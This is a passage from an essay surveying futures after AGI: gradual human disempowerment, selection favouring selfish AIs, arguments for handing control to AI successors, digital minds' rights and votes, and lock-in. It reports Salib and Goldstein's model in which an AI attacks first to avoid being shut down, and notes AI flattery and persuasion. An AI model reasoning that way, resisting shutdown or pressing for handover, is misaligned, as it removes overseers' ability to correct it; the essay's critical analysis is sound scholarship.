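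A basic income would keep people out of poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens depend on the state at a time when the state no longer needed them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't get food or land. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread AI could eliminate jobs and leave people unable to afford to survive. It recommends making sure that people's needs are met, which would prevent absolute disempowerment but not the relative kind.

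The main historical evidence is "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income rather than taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. This evidence is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway has been rich in oil and democratic for half a century. Pensioners are also evidence against the theory, since they pay little tax on work and never strike, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them because they vote. However, every oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old. A state that needed nobody would have no precedent, so history is weak evidence for either side.

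Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made a different objection in a comment on the paper. He doubted that people would lose control like this if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user wants. People could ask their AI advisers how to keep their influence and then follow the advice. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they deny that obedient AI is enough, and I think they are right. An honest adviser to a shoe company may have to tell its owner that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her managers with AI. Her competitors get the same advice, and they all follow it, producing an outcome nobody wanted. Advisers could help people negotiate a joint limit on such replacements, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

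*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. That assumption does need defending, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for a while, and AI needs data centres, power lines and political permission.

This is also the weakest step in the argument, because it requires people to fail to use their old powers while those powers still work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each power helps to undermine the others, as when companies spend their profits on lobbying against regulation. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landowners lost their dominance to industrialists despite starting with most of the advantages. But the landowners weren't ruined, and their decline took generations. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Andrew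 Critch, an AI researcher who gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control in a way that ends in extinction. For that to happen, voters would have to keep failing to act even as the damage became obvious.

### The selection argument

Even if people noticed in time, they might face evolutionary pressures more basic than lobbying. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom disputes the assumption that evolution tends to produce what we value. Music, humour and friendship may have spread because they helped our ancestors attract mates and form alliances. Software minds that can copy themselves and prove their skills in a standard test might not need any of these. Bostrom describes one future in which minds work constantly and have no fun, and another in which they hand over their mental functions one by one to efficient specialised programs, until no conscious minds are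 left.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the idea to AI systems. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as things vary, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, where "selfish" means only that a trait increases the AIs' influence at humans' expense, even if they intend no harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AIs that help people build smarter AIs that are harder to understand.

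A small difference in growth is enough. Suppose that most minds spend some of their income on things that people value, such as concerts and care for the old, and that their wealth grows at 18% a year. A few lean minds spend nothing on these and grow at 20%. If the lean minds own a fraction *x* of all wealth, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\left(\frac{1.20}{1.18}\right)^t$$

where *t* is the number of years. Starting from 1% of all wealth, the lean minds own 5% after a century, half after about 273 years and 98% after 500. They don't have to attack anyone.

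To stop this, the others would only have to cancel the difference. A yearly levy of 1.7% on the lean minds' wealth would bring their growth down to 18%. The levy is small, but collecting it is difficult:

- The collectors have to know which minds to tax. If consciousness is one of the things worth protecting, they need a way to detect it, which nobody has.
- They have to reach everyone. If lean minds with 1% of the world's wealth move somewhere the levy doesn't apply, the calculation starts again.
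- They have to continue for as long as the competition does.
- They have to keep their own values while holding more power than anyone else.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. A permanent ban on AGI would need something similar, with the same danger of tyranny.

A levy may not be necessary. In *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder Than Just Spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman argued that minds with good values can also reinvest everything while the race lasts and enjoy themselves afterwards. A conscious mind that loves music could postpone its concerts and grow at 20% like the rest. This works if the race ends and the mind still loves music afterwards. It doesn't help if being conscious itself uses a lot of resources. Growth also stops mattering once every resource has an owner who can defend it.

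Whether selection turns against us also depends on who does the selecting. People now buy AI systems, so systems that please people spread, though they may do so through flattery, which is one way selection already goes wrong. If AI-run companies become the main customers, systems that please those companies will spread. The selection argument therefore depends on people first gradually losing their influence as customers. Selection would then make that influence hard to win back.

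### Handover

Some people think humans should step aside. The best-known picture of this comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed a theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which DNA later replaced, and suggested that a second takeover was under way. He argued that culture already changes faster than genes, and that machines would soon be able to carry it on without us. He regarded these machines as our children, "ourselves in more potent form", as quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He also imagined that people could join them by having a robot surgeon replace their brains piece by piece with a program while they stayed awake.

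A good handover depends on its own series of steps. Developers have to create minds that would run the future better than we would, and people have to be able to tell that the developers have succeeded. Whoever is entitled to decide has to agree to the handover. The new minds then have to stay good once nobody can remove them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from experience, thinks it is inevitable that humans will be succeeded by either AI or humans enhanced by AI. He gave the podcaster Patel four reasons: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

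The first reason matters most, because a world that could coordinate might stop at any of the later stages. The last is plausible over a very long time, although the most intelligent people don't usually run countries. The argument is about what will happen. To argue that we should welcome it, Sutton adds that AI marks a transition from life that copies itself without understanding to minds that can design other minds. In *The future of AI*, he says we should embrace this with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

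Patel accepted Sutton's four steps but didn't share his optimism. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, so kinship alone is no reason to trust our successors. Sutton thinks people who dislike the present should be more open to change, and Patel replied that a Russian who hated the tsar still had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. If he means that, the condition would be very hard to meet, since most people would presumably say no.

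Hanson defends the family comparison in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He says that in the general theory of evolution, a descendant is anything similar to you that you help to bring about, so AI systems that inherit our culture are literally our descendants. That definition also covers a pebble that rolls because you kicked another pebble into it. Hanson replies that some descendants inherit far more than others, which is true, but parents don't love their children because they meet a definition of "descendant".

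Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so valuable that we would prefer it to run the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asks whether we shouldn't pass the flame to another torch that could carry it much further. But a torch can light another and keep burning, so his comparison gives no reason for humanity to end.

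The most careful case for handing control to AI systems comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI systems could be wiser, kinder and quicker than people, and that humans left in charge would probably get less than 1% of the future's potential value. That figure is the product of two guesses, each "below 10%". The blogger would hand over most important decisions only once AI systems were clearly not scheming, had consistent preferences, were good at philosophy, remained open to changing their minds and had proved themselves on smaller tasks such as running a company. Humans could keep the nearby part of space.

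Bentham's Bulldog compares this to electing representatives, who also make decisions for us. The important difference is that voters can remove their representatives. A trial run also can't fully test how a mind behaves once nobody can overrule it, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares raise about AI seizing power.

The step most likely to fail in a handover to AI is judging whether the successor is worthy. Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some chatbots have already persuaded users to campaign for chatbots' rights, but few people think those chatbots had discovered moral truths. An AI that was much better at persuasion might convince us it was a worthy successor even if it wasn't.

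Kulveit also tries to explain why such views spread. People who build AI know the arguments that it might end humanity, but they also want to be good, to be on the winning side and to believe in progress. This conflict is uncomfortable, and seeing humanity's replacement as a noble project removes the discomfort. The explanation fits some successionists better than others, since Moravec had the idea decades before anyone was close to building AGI. It also doesn't settle whether successionists are wrong, because people can believe true things for comforting reasons. But it does give AI developers a good reason to be suspicious if they find the view attractive.

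People at AI companies are now debating whether humanity should hand over some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report that executives outside Anthropic are criticising support for such a handover, which they say is common inside the company. Jan Leike of Anthropic rejects a handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. He thinks this would need a cap on the rate of progress that nobody yet knows how to set. The essay concludes that no company has an alternative plan for superintelligence that is clearly better than a handover.

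### Would it be a loss?

If software minds killed everyone, that would be wrong on nearly every moral view. To see what else might be lost, suppose that people gradually stop having children, nobody dies early, and the last human dies contented in 2200, leaving the Earth to software minds.

In one version of this future, the software minds are rich and brilliant, and they build cities and prove theorems, but none of them is conscious. Bostrom has called this a "Disneyland with no children". In the other version, they are conscious and extremely happy but share none of our projects. They have deleted Shakespeare's works to save space, and they have no families and tell no stories.

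| What matters morally | Nobody is conscious | Happy, with none of our projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | A loss, if human lives would have been good | A gain, if there is more happiness than humans would have had |
| Satisfied desires | A loss, unless desires count without consciousness | Theirs are satisfied, many of ours are not |
| Happiness, knowledge, friendship and beauty | A very large loss | Part gain, part loss |
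| Harm to particular people | No loss, if nobody alive minds | No loss, if nobody alive minds |
| Loyalty to humanity | A loss | A loss |

Someone who cares only about harm to particular people can be calm about both futures if nobody alive minds, since the people who would have lived after 2200 never exist to be harmed. But that is a demanding condition. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do depends on others coming after us. A researcher working on a cure that is fifty years away would have little reason to go on if she knew there would be no patients. On his view, the last generations would lose something even if they lived long and comfortable lives.

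Loyalty is the simplest reason to object to the happy successors. *Why I am not a successionist* doesn't claim that biological humans are objectively more valuable, and compares a preference for humanity to preferring one's own family over similar strangers. A critic can say that people have used the same reasoning to justify racism. Most of us, however, think a mother may save her own child before two strangers, but may not kill them to get her child a better school. Loyalty of that kind would allow humans to refuse to disappear, but not to mistreat conscious software.

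In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some future beings might matter more than humans, as we think humans matter more than frogs. If so, loyalty to humans would have to outweigh a stronger moral claim on the other side. But their greater importance wouldn't mean that humans should disappear, just as ours is no reason to get rid of frogs.

A civilisation of happy software minds might also look identical from outside to one whose minds felt nothing. Minds trained on human writing would describe joy and grief fluently whether or not they felt anything. Faggella titled his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", but nobody knows how to check whether such minds are conscious. People who meant to create the happy civilisation could create the unfeeling one and never find out.

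This gamble looks surprisingly good if we care only about total happiness. Suppose there were 240 software minds for every person alive today, as a hundredfold rise in energy use might allow. If there were only a 1% chance that they were conscious, and each would then be as happy as a person, the expected total happiness would be more than twice what humanity has now. By this reasoning, we should accept a 99% chance of ending all happiness on Earth. I take that as a reason to distrust the argument, though some philosophers would accept the conclusion.

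But even someone who accepted it would not need to replace anyone. Leaving people the energy they use now would reduce the number of those software minds by only 1%, and would keep some happiness in the world if the software turned out to feel nothing.

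## Futures that humans share with software minds

Humans could also remain in a world full of software minds, on good or bad terms with them. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. Tegmark asked about superintelligence rather than AGI, so the last column below refers to superintelligence. "Cyborgs" are people with machine parts, and "uploads" are emulated people.

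| Scenario | Who holds power | Do humans remain? | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Yes | Exists, in confinement |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes | Banned |
| Reversion | Low-technology communities like the Amish | Yes | Abandoned with other technology |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, without private property | Yes | Never built |
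| Libertarian utopia | Property owners, human and machine | Yes | Exists |
| Gatekeeper | Mostly humans, but an AI blocks any second superintelligence | Yes | One exists, others suppressed |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI, openly | Yes | Exists |
| Protector god | An AI, in hiding | Yes | Exists |
| Zookeeper | An AI | Some, in captivity | Exists |
| Descendants | AIs | No, after a graceful exit | Exists |
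| Conquerors | AIs | No | Exists |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | Never built |

Five of these futures depend on people or machines stopping superintelligence, or on nobody building it. In the egalitarian utopia, according to the consultancy Innovation Vista, people lack an incentive to build it. But few of the five clearly rule out AGI. The egalitarian utopia already contains AGI, because an upload can do human cognitive work. The gatekeeper is itself a superintelligence. Most of the futures on the list could therefore still happen if AGI is inevitable.

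Humans remain in nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but that count is not evidence of how likely humans are to remain, since he could have listed more kinds of conquest and fewer utopias. In an online poll, *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), he also asked people which future they preferred. The first 14,866 respondents all chose to take a survey about his book, so their favourite is a poor guide to what the public would choose.

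### Humans rule and AI serves

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that under current law, an AI system is its maker's property and has no legal rights or duties. The owner can copy, alter or delete it at will, and courts and police will back the owner. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

The arrangement lasts as long as the AI obeys and humans keep control of the hardware. It could end if control is seized or gradually lost. It could also go badly even if the AI always obeys, because a few people might use it to rule everyone else. Tegmark's "enslaved god", for example, is safe for humanity only if the people who control it are. To reduce this risk, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, want several groups in society to share control of any AI army or police force.

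It also matters whether the servants have experiences of their own. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 73% chance that somebody will create one, about a 50% chance that this happens before 2050, and a 4.5% chance that it happens before 2026. Dividing the second median by the first would give an 81% chance that people create digital minds if they can, but medians can't strictly be combined this way. The sample is also small, and people who doubt that computers can be conscious are less likely to become experts on digital minds.

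If the experts are right, obedient software minds could be slaves. Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, people shouldn't make it work without that consent. But they add that consent isn't enough, because a developer could design a mind to agree to anything, or find one unusually compliant mind and copy it a billion times.

Companies have barely begun to act on such worries. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that developers spend perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running an AI on storing enough information to revive it later. Such storage is cheap, but it does nothing for an AI that is miserable while it runs.

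### AI rules and protects humans

An AI that ruled as a benevolent dictator could have the same powers as one that kept people like zoo animals. The two would differ in what they thought was good for people. An AI that cared a great deal about keeping people alive and very little about letting them choose would keep them in comfortable captivity. People who noticed the mistake would have no way to correct it, so the developers would need to get the AI's values right before it took power.

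Such a ruler would have little to fear from humans. The threats to the arrangement would come from other software minds, or from changes in the ruler as it designed its successors. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority are happy, want to protect humans, and will pass this wish on to the minds they design.

Many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that and creating AIs that want to look after us. Parents can leave an embryo's genes alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some goals for an AI. And an engineered child might have other desires that conflict with obedience, while a well-designed AI might not. Shulman and Bostrom also think it could be reasonable for digital minds to spend some resources supporting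 humans, as people now do for the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

These replies make a stronger case that the minds wouldn't suffer than that they would be free. An AI that could want only our welfare might be content, but its agreement would be very weak evidence that we had treated it fairly.

### Humans merge with machines

If people became part machine or moved into computers altogether, humans and software minds might eventually no longer be separate groups. That would remove one reason for conflict, and the people who merged would bring human memories and attachments with them.

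Competition could undo a partial merger between a human brain and software. If a tenth of the merged mind's thinking still had to pass through the brain at its usual speed, the whole mind could never work more than ten times as fast as the unaided person. A rival that ran entirely in software would have no such limit. People who wanted to keep up would have to give the brain less and less to do, until it contributed almost nothing.

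Becoming an emulation avoids the bottleneck, but the standard method destroys the brain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person could survive this the way people survive a coma. If they are wrong, everyone who becomes an emulation this way dies, leaving a copy that is sure it survived.

Merged minds would also be easier to tamper with. A government could edit its citizens to make them loyal, and an employer could press its staff to edit out their interest in their families. Even a voluntary change might be hard to undo, because a woman who edits herself to love her job may no longer want to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of a mind could watch the results of a change and veto it. This would work only if nobody had tampered with the saved version and the new version had to obey it.

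### Shared law and property

Hanson expects humans to keep their property because ems would use the same courts and banks. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that humans would be safer if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue people who damaged them. Corporations, which also aren't human, already have these rights.

The argument is about AI that can plan, wants some things its owner doesn't, and is strong enough that a fight could go either way. The owner has every reason to switch such a system off or retrain it, since any time it spends on its own goals is a waste of the owner's chips. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, where a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down:

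| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think the obvious solutions fail. Threatening to punish the AI is useless if it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be switched off would burden humans without benefiting them, so they would be tempted to revoke it before the AI became too strong. The two sides could sign a contract not to fight, but if either broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

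Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend as it liked, and either party could sue if the other cheated. Salib and Goldstein value each trade at 3 for each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Fines would also begin to deter an AI that had savings to lose. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, such as an experiment in which Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AGIs would also lead to better economic outcomes.

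But the prospect of trade doesn't remove the danger of war, even in Salib and Goldstein's model. If one side expects the other to attack, attacking still earns it 1,000 and trading earns it nothing. Peace and war are now both stable, as racing and restraint were for two countries that feared AGI. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help by giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other, which would be an improvement but would still depend on trust.

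The model also assumes that both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only for patient traders. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

$$\frac{3}{d}$$

and this exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006. Put in yearly terms, an AI that discounts the future by 5% a year would have to gain more than 250 a year from trade. That takes about 84 trades, which is easy if humans have enough to sell.

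Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable after AI surpasses us at everything. The most serious problem is that an AI would have reason to keep the peace only if it gained more by trading with a person than by taking her land and energy, and the land that feeds one person might power 80 software minds. They accept that their scheme stops protecting humans if human labour becomes worthless. In a footnote, they mention a "dead hand", a system that would destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. This would make conquest less profitable, but it could also go off by mistake.

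Rights for AI therefore look most useful in the period when AI is dangerous but still needs us. They might also shorten that period by helping AI systems grow rich enough to no longer need us.

### Twenty million new voters

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights. This view will be hard to defend if some software minds are conscious, and harder still if they are emulations of people who used to vote. But democracy as we know it can't work if voters can copy themselves.

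Suppose a country has 10 million voters, one of whom is an emulation. The night before a referendum, she makes 20 million copies of herself. Together they have 20,000,001 of the country's 30 million votes, just over two-thirds, which in many countries is enough to change the constitution. At a kilowatt each, the copies would need as much power as twenty very large data centres, but only until they had voted. The electricity would cost about $2 million an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, though renting the hardware would cost more.

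Shulman and Bostrom suggest three remedies. The copies could share their maker's vote, the state could issue a limited number of permits for new minds, or it could require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. They later add that governments might limit the political power of illegally made copies.

| Remedy | What happens in the referendum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
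| Copies share one vote | Each gets about a twenty-millionth of a vote | Copies who have lived apart for decades still share it |
| Permits for new minds | She can't legally make most of the copies | The state has to inspect private computers |
| A bond for each new mind | At $10,000 each, she needs $200 billion | The very rich can still buy an election |
| No vote for illegal copies | The copies can't vote | It punishes them for what their maker did |
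| No votes for software | Neither she nor the copies can vote | The state governs conscious minds without their consent |

Making copies share one vote is the neatest remedy for this case because it removes any reason to make them. But a political party could easily get around the rule by training 20 million slightly different minds that all supported it, because none of them would be a copy.

Permits would also stop the party, although they may only delay the result. If software minds made up 5 million of the 10 million voters and their number grew by 2% a year while the human population stayed the same, they would have two-thirds of the vote after 35 years. Making new minds wait 18 years to vote, as humans do, would have little effect if the law counted subjective time, because a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human would reach 18 in less than a week.

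A sensible constitution would probably combine permits with shared votes. With either, officials would need to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a software inspector that searches a machine, reports whether it has found a crime, and then deletes everything else it saw, though the owner would have to trust that it had done so.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it doesn't fit. The voting problem supports this criticism, because every remedy in the table assumes that officials can count minds, but two copies that merge their memories every night might be one voter or two.

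A basic income has a similar problem. If the country pays each of its 10 million citizens $20,000 a year, the total is $200 billion. Split among 30 million humans and software minds, the same sum gives each $6,667. A person in a rich country could hardly live on this, but it would pay for more than seven years of electricity for a software mind that used a kilowatt. If the software minds spent the surplus on more copies, the next year's payment would be even smaller.

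### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Some digital minds might also have stronger claims to resources than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from what others give up that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total wellbeing, would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

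A digital mind might get more well-being than a human from the same resources in several ways. It could be cheap to run, or fast enough to experience a thousand years in one of ours. Its designers could give it desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist, or make it capable of far greater pleasure than humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few seconds in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can increase the number it is likely to have by nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains much stronger than our best pleasures, and designers needn't do the same.

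Suppose a human and a digital mind have 100 units of resources to divide, and that the human gets 1 unit of wellbeing from each while the digital mind gets 1,000. Three familiar ideas of fairness then give completely different answers:

| Aim | Human's resources | Digital mind's resources | Human's wellbeing | Digital mind's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total wellbeing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
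| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Equal wellbeing | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Among humans these aims conflict much less, because most people get roughly similar benefits from food or shelter. A super-beneficiary would force us to choose between them. Aiming for equal wellbeing would overwhelmingly favour the human, so not every theory of fairness requires us to give way. But Shulman and Bostrom are right that the problem doesn't arise only for utilitarians, since a hospital that treats whoever would benefit most would stop treating humans.

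*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate large numbers of digital minds with individual super-beneficiaries. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of their main reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous. A billion ordinary minds aren't a super-beneficiary, and each has only an ordinary claim. The distinction matters because limits on copying could deal with the billion minds but not with one mind that feels a thousand times as much as an ordinary one.

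Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would get 99.99% of what they wanted. If total wealth were large enough, humans would be enormously rich, and Shulman and Bostrom think most people might find this at least 90% as good as having everything.

That proviso matters because output has to grow more than ten-thousandfold before 0.01% of it exceeds what humanity has today. If energy use on Earth rose a hundredfold, to 2,000 terawatts, the human share would be 0.2 terawatts, or a hundredth of what we use now. The compromise would be a disaster for humans if software minds were confined to Earth, and is generous only if they can draw on resources beyond it.

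Bostrom and Shulman's later list is more favorable to us. They suggest a plausible case for giving existing humanity a significant share of all accessible resources, such as 10%. Ten percent of the same 2,000 terawatts would be ten times what we use now.

### Why an arrangement could last

Human regimes end partly because rulers die, heirs want other things, officials reinterpret orders, and soldiers change sides. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution's founders could store a detailed record of their values, or even emulations of themselves, for AI officials to consult when unsure what to do. The three think an institution run this way could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

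Errors would build up in a single record, but comparing copies can correct them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy has a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years intact. If officials keep eleven copies, compare them every year and restore any that disagree with the majority, the record is lost only when at least six are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about four in ten billion each year, so the record has a better than 99.9% chance of lasting a million years.

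This assumes the copies fail independently. A hacker who gained access to all eleven, or a flaw in the original, would defeat the scheme. The institution would also have to stay stronger than any rival and survive natural disasters, and its AI officials would have to pursue the founders' goals. If developers couldn't reliably give AI systems the goals they intended, they might lock in goals nobody had chosen.

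Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals build to enforce an agreement between them. Each rival would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. One solution is for the less skilled side to design the bot, if it can, and the more skilled side to inspect it.

Humans who share the world with fast minds may need this kind of stability. Caplan gave the reason when he doubted that Hanson's human investors would keep their property. If minds running at a thousand times human speed had one war, revolution or mass confiscation per century of their own time, a human would face 800 of them in an 80-year life. Even with a 99% chance of getting through each one safely, the human would have only a 0.03% chance of getting through them all.

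The technology that could protect human property for a million years could also protect a tyranny or preserve an honest mistake. If the governments of 1750 had been able to lock in their laws, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that would remove the will to reverse them. A constitution that was very hard to overthrow but fairly easy to amend might be a good compromise, although the main risk would then be abuse by whoever controlled the amendments.

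Lock-in also affects whether a ban on AGI could be permanent. Human enforcers could hardly keep the yearly risk of failure low enough for a ban to last ten thousand years, but AI enforcers might. Bostrom and Shulman think that such enforcers, or treaty bots, would for many purposes have to be at least as capable as humans. Someone would have to build them before they could stop anyone from building a second AGI, as Tegmark's gatekeeper blocks a second superintelligence.
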